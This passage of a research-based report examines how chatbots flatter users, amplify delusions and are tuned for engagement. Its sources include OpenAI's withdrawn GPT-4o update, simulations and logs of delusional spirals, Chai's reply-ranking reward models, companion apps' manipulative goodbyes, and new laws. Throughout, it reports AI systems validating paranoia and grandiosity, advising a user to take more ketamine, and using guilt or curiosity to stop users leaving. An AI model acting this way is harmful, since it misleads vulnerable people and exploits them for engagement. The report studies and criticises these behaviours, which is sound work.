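Suppose, for example, that a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 8. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.4. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6.5, even though the replies and users' liking for flattery are the same.

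The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and released it, a decision it later called wrong. Standard tests had also missed most of the harm in an earlier experiment by Williams and colleagues with simulated gameable users.

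OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. The company said the withdrawn model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

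### The part played by return visits

OpenAI's posts say that its A/B tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", but don't specify which patterns counted in April. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the winning version, known internally as HH. By then, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure for the team.

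A member of the group responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters the group had warned that HH felt off because it validated users too readily and did too much to keep the conversation going. This matches OpenAI's account of the testers' doubts, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that return visits helped HH win.

OpenAI used ratings to train the model, and managers apparently used return visits to help choose between a handful of finished candidates. Nobody has reported that OpenAI trained the model directly on return visits. Choosing a candidate partly by return visits is also engagement optimisation, much like Upworthy's choice between headlines, though with far fewer options.

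OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful. Usefulness is often the reason people come back, but they may also come back for praise. Testers preferred HH, while the most vocal users complained about it almost immediately, though people who complain in public may not be typical. These reactions don't establish whether HH's appeal was its usefulness or its praise.

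The withdrawal also changed less than it seemed to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic. HH was fully available for only about three days, so it can't explain delusions that developed over weeks or months. GG and other versions of GPT-4o are more plausible causes.

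### How five agreements become a conviction

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that their colleagues are plotting against them. They describe their suspicion to a chatbot, and it agrees. They treat this as they would the opinion of a sensible friend, who would be twice as likely to agree if the plot were real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then gives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the plot is real ÷ chance of agreement if it is not)

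Each agreement doubles the odds.

| Agreements so far | Odds that the plot is real | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

But a chatbot that always agrees would also agree if there were no plot, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and belief should stay at 10% however often the chatbot agrees. If it agreed with 90% of true suspicions and 80% of false ones, five agreements would justify raising belief only to 17%. Even 17% is too high, because five replies from one chatbot in one conversation are not independent.

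The person has done the arithmetic correctly but misjudged how readily the chatbot agrees. The mistake is hard to notice during the conversation because they never see what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite view.

Grandiose beliefs can grow in the same way. The New York Times reported a case in which ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. Someone who hears this has a reason not to check it, because it is pleasant to believe. A suspicious person may instead distrust the friends and relatives who could correct them.

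### Feedback between user and chatbot

The example leaves out the user's influence on the chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, describes a loop of "bidirectional belief amplification". Folie à deux is a rare condition in which two people share and strengthen a delusion. In this loop, a user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a stronger version. The chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far.

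People with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions, may be at particular risk. They tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence. In terms of the example, they may more than double the odds after each agreement.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, and another played the chatbot. When either side's message was more paranoid, the other's next message tended to be more paranoid too. But the researchers had told both copies how to behave, and had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulations show that the loop can occur between two language models, but they did not measure any person's beliefs.

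Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, removed human reasoning errors from the problem altogether. Their simulated user applies Bayes' rule perfectly to a question with two possible answers, starting at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
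2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever will best support the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the report is honest.

Each report multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so a user who starts at 50% confidence in the false answer reaches 99% once the reports for it outnumber those against it by twelve. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how often the user reached 99% within 100 rounds. Users almost never did so with an honest chatbot. They did so significantly more often even at π = 0.1, and in half of the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

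In this model, an early run of misleading evidence makes the user lean slightly the wrong way. The user then states the false opinion more often, and the chatbot supports it, even though it isn't trying to convince the user of anything.

Two remedies reduced the problem but did not solve it. A chatbot limited to true evidence still misled users by selecting what suited them. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was, were misled much less often. They noticed when it flattered them most of the time and discounted what it said, so moderate sycophancy was more dangerous to them than extreme sycophancy. True but selective evidence misled these users more than invented evidence, probably because it left fewer signs of bias.

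The model gives a mechanism, but its numbers are not predictions about people. The modelled user has no friends, newspapers or other sources of evidence, and begins undecided. Few people begin undecided about whether they are living in a simulation, and in the model a stronger initial belief in the truth lowered the rate of delusion.

### Conversations from 19 people

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated logs containing 390,447 messages. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a great scientific or mystical discovery. A language model labelled about 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

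The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of another, and how quickly the effect faded. The table gives this influence in log-odds, where each unit multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns the affected speaker takes before the influence falls by half.

| Influence | Strength at first | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
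|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's effect on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Sycophancy may be only part of the problem, because a chatbot also tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. A good test would therefore check both whether it avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

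A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs significantly better than one without it. This shows that the chatbot's messages help to predict what the user writes next, but not that they cause it. If a conversation stays on a cosmic mission for an hour, delusional messages from both sides will cluster together regardless of who keeps it on that subject. The people who donated their logs also mostly came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and Mehta and colleagues had no logs from people who raised strange ideas with a chatbot and then dropped them.

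### Cases and estimates

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. Not all of these crises involved delusions. According to Chandra and colleagues, the Human Line Project, the support group that most of the logs came from, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. Two of the psychiatrists who wrote *Technological folie à deux* had seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy that can bring grandiose ideas.

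Individual cases rarely show what caused a delusion. One New York accountant with no history of mental illness came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on ChatGPT's advice, which was dangerous whatever caused the delusion. But ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality, and nobody can separate its effects from those of the conversations.

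OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a much broader estimate. In October 2025, about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI warned that its method produces false alarms, which matter a great deal when the rate is this low. A detector that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 healthy users would give the same result even if nobody was ill.

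The figure also needs a comparison with how common psychosis is anyway. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, more than 2.5 million of them would have had the condition before using it. The figure therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT increased psychosis, but it does show that a chatbot with this many users can be expected to talk to a very large number of people who are vulnerable to having a delusion confirmed. Studies have suggested that between 5 and 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, a much larger group than those with a diagnosis.

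### Distorted conversations that users liked

Anthropic has published newer figures for its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, and 0.048% contained signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's share of weekly users.

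In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were following them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, it assured people that they were prophets or divine beings. Claude validated what users already believed much more often than it invented claims outright, and most of these conversations escalated. Some users later sent confrontational messages or ended relationships.

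The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when people had acted on Claude's advice in a way that seemed to conflict with their own values, often because they said they regretted it.

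This contrast shows a weakness in training on approval. Someone who loses a friend over a message Claude wrote may come back and complain, but someone whom Claude has convinced of a conspiracy will probably thank it, because they believe it was right. Waiting for users' considered judgement would not help if the conversation has changed how they judge.

The ratings are limited evidence because few people leave them and each applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the rate of potentially disempowering replies. A more careful reward may therefore avoid encouraging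 such replies without doing much to reduce them.

### Experiments on flattery, trust and return

Experiments can test whether agreement itself makes people trust a chatbot more. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 Americans received either sycophantic or more critical replies about personal conflicts. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a dispute from their own lives in a live eight-turn chat.

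Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the other one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the experiments with imagined disputes, neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human wrote the reply significantly changed how right they felt.

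This is the best evidence that a chatbot's agreement can both change a person's judgement and raise engagement. It also supports the New York Times's account of HH, in which users came back more often to the more flattering version. But Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to return, not whether they did, and believing you were right in a quarrel is very different from having a delusion. Part of the difference may also have arisen because the critical chatbot made people doubt themselves.

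### What would settle the question of cause

This evidence doesn't establish how often chatbots cause delusions. The cases lack a comparison group, the company estimates lack a baseline, and the donated logs come from people who had already become delusional. The experiments do establish cause, but for milder effects on people who were mostly well. People have also long had delusions about new technology that didn't necessarily cause them, such as the belief that the radio or television was talking about them. Some of ChatGPT's users might have become ill at the same time without it, with delusions about something else.

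A chatbot could still do serious harm without causing any new cases of psychosis. It could make a passing suspicion last longer, or persuade someone to act on it. Unlike a radio, it can also answer a person's questions and advise them to stop talking to their family.

Trying to make people delusional would be unethical, as Mehta and colleagues point out, but companies could randomly give some users a less sycophantic model and compare the outcomes. OpenAI's A/B test of HH did the reverse, giving some users a more sycophantic model, but it was probably too small to reveal such rare harm. If HH had doubled the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.14%, a test with 10,000 people in each group would have found about 7 in one and 14 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million people in each group, the expected numbers would be 700 and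 1,400.

### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also make people less suspicious. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot told to argue against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to theories about events that were still unfolding.

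These results are evidence against the idea that talking with an AI naturally makes people more suspicious. They also show that argument can persuade people who believe in conspiracies, at least when it addresses their particular reasons.

Language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people were no less susceptible to being misled by the models than to being informed by them. Arguments against conspiracies did produce more of the large changes in belief, and they improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, whereas arguments for conspiracies had little effect on the posts. A later correction could undo the damage.

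Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This is more encouraging than the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot limited to true evidence could still mislead. The findings are compatible because the restriction reduced harm in both. In practice, a model that has to be accurate may also give the evidence on both sides in a single reply, whereas the simulated chatbot reported one piece at a time and, when flattering the user, picked the piece that suited the user better.

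The experiments don't show that a chatbot can argue someone out of a psychotic delusion. Directly contradicting delusions is often ineffective in therapy, and a person who has been told for weeks that they are a prophet is in a different position from a volunteer who agreed to discuss the moon landings.

### How newer models score

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, then updated GPT-5 in October. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI scored the October version as behaving as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. Clinicians who compared replies judged that the October version gave 39% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. They agreed on which replies were desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, so any score depends partly on who is judging.

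This is a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote the test and set the standard. The 27% result also shows how badly a model described as safer could still do. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team tested GPT-5 independently, praised its advice but found it missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations, where delusions seem to develop.

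Ordinary flattery was also widespread in models from other companies. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of disputes in which people on a Reddit forum had agreed that the user was in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of actions involving things like deception or harm. A model that handles a psychiatric emergency well can still approve of a user lying to a friend.

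GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues asked it to. This is encouraging, but refusing an instruction to mislead is easier than noticing, a hundred messages into a conversation, that a worried user has been building a conspiracy theory with the chatbot's help. All these scores are also for models that companies have since replaced, so newer models need their own tests.

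Commercial pressure also remains. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Some users did want the old model back. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Fortune (2026) reports that many objected to the colder personality of its successor. Their loyalty is hard to interpret, since they may have stayed because the model suited them or because they had become attached to it.

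## Companion chatbots and the difficulty of leaving

Some users grew attached to GPT-4o even though OpenAI marketed it as an assistant. Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai sell attachment, through chatbots that play friends, partners or fictional characters. The wish for attachment can become an attention vulnerability if it makes a conversation hard to end, though it is not a weakness in itself.

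Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or adverts, so they gain when people stay longer. Chai Research is one of the few companies to have published its methods for getting people to stay longer.

### Selecting replies that keep people talking

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe Chai's method at a time when its app had millions of daily users. The chatbot was a small language model that the company had trained further on novels, because ordinary dialogue made it bland. A second model, the reward model, learned from millions of excerpts of users' conversations to predict whether a reply would keep the user chatting. The two then worked together on every message:

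1. The chatbot wrote four possible replies.
2. The reward model scored each one.
3. The user saw only the reply with the highest score.

This is closer to ranking a feed than to the training in Williams and colleagues' experiments, since the chatbot itself never changed.

The simplest version labelled a reply engaging if the user answered it and unengaging if it was the last in the conversation. This rule nearly always penalises a friendly "goodnight", because the user then leaves, and rewards a reply that draws one more message from someone about to go. Irvine and colleagues don't report whether the system learned to delay goodbyes, but their labels would have rewarded it for doing so. By contrast, Meta's training for heart reactions produced a chatbot that said "bye" too often.

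Chai tested three reward models on new users for 30 days and compared them with the same chatbot without a reward model. Users could press a button to ask for a different reply, and the company treated each press as a sign of dissatisfaction.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
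| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Avoiding replies that users rejected increased return visits twice as much, which suggests that many people came back because the chatbot annoyed them less. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar tension with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. The people who had the longest conversations with Zo started fewer of them, though this is only a correlation.

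In another test, Chai trained a reward model to pick replies that would earn four stars, the top rating, but conversations did not become detectably longer. This may be because the replies people rate most highly aren't the ones that keep them talking. However, the model also had little to learn from, since 84% of all ratings were four stars. Chai did not ask users whether they were glad of the extra time, or measure whether lonely users stayed longest.

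### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two people then judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

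The share of manipulative answers was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The study's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and the average across all six apps is 31%.

The audit can't show whether these answers came from engagement optimisation, a developer's instructions or the text a model learned from, which includes fiction where lovers beg each other to stay. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, although its 2023 labels would have favoured such replies. It may have changed its system before the audit.

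De Freitas and colleagues next tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received either an ordinary reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

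| Answer to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers in the audit | Further time in the chat | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
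| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Guilt ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers used two tactics. All five tactics tested kept people in the chat significantly longer. The study's best-known result, up to 14 times more engagement, is based on message counts and a very low baseline. People sent 0.23 further messages on average after an ordinary goodbye and 3.6 after the hint of something more to say. The difference in time was 82 seconds.

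People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, while the other tactics made some people angry enough to write back, usually briefly. A further experiment with 1,160 people confirmed the role of curiosity. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but people expected to enjoy continuing no more than the control group did. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat, so its effect doesn't depend on a bond with the companion.

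Many people also stayed out of politeness. Among those who replied to a manipulative answer, about 43% replied politely, and 75% said again that they were leaving. This is unusually direct evidence of people continuing to engage after saying they wanted to stop. But the researchers had told everyone to say goodbye, so some participants may not have wanted to leave.

The risks to companies came mainly from tactics that people found needy or controlling. Guilt and restraint made people much more inclined to leave the app, criticise it to others and think that the company deserved to be sued. The hint held people longest and did not significantly increase any of these reactions. A company that tested all five tactics and tracked complaints as well as time spent would therefore keep the hint, which users are least likely to object to.

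In real use of three chatbots, people said goodbye in 12 to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. The rate is higher in longer conversations partly because a word like "bye" has more chances to appear. Staying an extra minute or two is also far from compulsive use.

### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether people come to want a companion more while liking it less. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of a Llama model that corresponds to seeking a relationship (showing emotion, joking, confiding and taking an interest in the user). They added or subtracted this pattern to make versions of the model that ranged from very cold to very warm, then randomly assigned 2,028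 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
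| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People's preference for the warm versions over the cold ones shrank by 62%, about half because they came to like the warm versions less and half because they came to like the cold ones more. People in every group also grew sadder at parting from the chatbot, and this sadness grew slightly faster with the warm versions. Friendships also lose their novelty as attachment deepens, so this pattern alone need not be worrying. But people felt less understood as the weeks went on, and the month of conversations brought no measurable benefit to their health.

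Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four profiles by whether their wanting and liking of the chatbot rose or fell. They found that 23% came to want the chatbot more and like it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency. That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because random changes in the two scores would put about a quarter of people in each profile. The comparison between groups is more informative, because the warm versions produced one additional person with this profile for every 23 users, which implies roughly 25% of users instead of 21%. When people also discussed emotional subjects, there was one additional person for every 11 users.

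Moderately warm versions of the chatbot were the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. A company that adjusted warmth to please users would therefore end up near the level that creates the most attachment, even if it never measured attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to that level. Developers often train on ratings from first conversations, which would exaggerate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

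### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In an earlier trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

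People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. For the same amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than text users (coefficients of −0.03 and −0.11, on four- and five-point scales). Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones (0.03) but reduced dependence (−0.06). The most human-sounding design was therefore not the most harmful, at least over a month of light use.

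Participants ended the month very slightly less lonely, but they also saw a little less of other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, even after accounting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. This is the trial's most quoted result, but the researchers did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, and people whose month was going badly may have turned to it more.

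In the trial, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were more likely to end up lonely, and those who had used companion apps before became more dependent. These exploratory results are the closest the trial comes to identifying who is vulnerable. They fit with *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which found that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million weekly users.

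Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They found that personal conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans for discussing personal matters, an effect the dependence scale had missed. In their own experiments, people chose to confide in a human or an AI and were then assigned one or the other at random. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had wanted a human. They rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI.

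### Relief from loneliness and its limits

In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most of the young adults interviewed about romantic AI companions felt that the relationship had improved their wellbeing. Some used a companion to cope between therapy sessions, and one said, "I didn't want advice; I just wanted someone to listen." Another did not know whether the companion had given the right answer or only the one they wanted to hear. These accounts deserve weight because the users endorse the relationship on reflection, but people who gave up a companion after being hurt by it might give different accounts.

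Trials have found that some chatbots can reduce loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, the app with no manipulative goodbyes, on students over six weeks. Loneliness fell among students with and without the app, but significantly faster among those who had it. They used it about three and a half days a week when the study required only two, so an app can apparently attract voluntary use without making it hard to leave. But a 21-day trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games, found no overall difference in loneliness.

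Longer use may also displace time with other people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive or personal use spent less time with others in person and had slightly lower wellbeing. The second survey measured use, time with others and wellbeing at the same point, so people with little company may have turned to the app rather than lost company because of it. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not take part in the second survey.

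In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD and increased in-person contact, though general wellbeing did not change. Among those who answered a survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

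This is better evidence of displacement, but it reveals little about attachment. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said they had started asking friends and colleagues the questions they used to ask the chatbot. An assistant can apparently reduce human contact just by being useful, even when users aren't emotionally attached to it.

Flattery may also make chatbots harder to leave, by making conversation with people seem like more effort. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,400 Americans were assigned to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The effect named in the title could raise engagement even if the chatbot uses no tricks to stop users leaving, because talking to people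 becomes less appealing.

### Character.AI in court

The trials exclude the people involved in the worst allegations. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) describes investigations by American states and foreign regulators, and lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. Even if the conversations were proven harmful, that would not by itself show that the app's design exploited the children's attachment to keep them talking.

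Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and agreed to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. Courts may take a long time to examine the allegations, because an American bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company. The bankruptcy is not evidence for the allegations, since companies fail for many reasons.

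Character.ai's service is meant to continue after its planned sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app and its AI models, at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The sale includes 21 million user accounts and still needs court approval. A new owner would have the same financial reasons to keep those users talking.

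### Laws on companion design

The first American laws on companion chatbots dealt mainly with disclosure and suicide prevention. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI and referrals to crisis services, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains. California's SB 243 adds a prompt every three hours suggesting that minors take a break. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that SB 243 lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement found in later laws.

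Several of those take effect on 1 January 2027:

- **Washington** requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the examples of building a romantic bond and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.
- **Oregon** requires companies to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.
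- **New York** bans a dozen features for under-18s, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and claims to have emotions. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor's memo mentions chatbots that feign sadness when a young user leaves, which closely matches the guilt tactic in the farewell study.

The wording will be hard to apply. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say was the most effective tactic in the experiments, but Washington's rule might not cover it because the hint need not express any emotion or prolong a relationship.

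California took another approach in September 2026, with a law that sets time limits for minors who use chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Time limits are easier to enforce than a ban on flattery, but session length may be the wrong thing to limit. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who felt dependent on chatbots used them more often than others, but not for significantly longer at a time. A reminder after three hours would miss anyone who opens the app thirty times a day for five minutes, though a limit on total daily use would still affect some of these users.

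The experiments on farewells and on warmth included only adults, but the new laws restricting engagement techniques protect only minors.

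## Three ways to limit exploitation: audits, changed ranking and law

The new laws on AI companions ban tactics that an inspector can recognise by reading a conversation. A feed is harder to inspect, because each item may be harmless by itself and the harm may depend on who receives it. Suppose a feed has learned to serve casino videos to compulsive gamblers. An auditor could look for that association in the model, the company could change what its ranking rewards, or a regulator could treat the result as illegal.

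### Testing a model for a vulnerability

Strümke and colleagues propose several tests, starting with the training data, because a model can't extract information that its data don't contain. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could have learned to recognise depression would list the known signs, such as irregular sleep and hopeless messages, and check whether the data could reveal them. If not, the model passes. Most large platforms would probably fail this test, because they log when people are awake and what they linger on.

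Another test compares how an advertising model scores two groups of people, one known to have low impulse control and one that does not. If the model rates many more of the impulsive group as likely buyers, Strümke and colleagues conclude that it is probably exploiting the trait. If nobody has labelled the users for the trait, the auditor can train a separate detector for it, called "model C", and check whether the advertising model gives higher scores to the people the detector flags.

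That conclusion is a little premature, because a video recommender would also score chess players differently. The auditor would still need evidence that people regret the result or have tried to stop.

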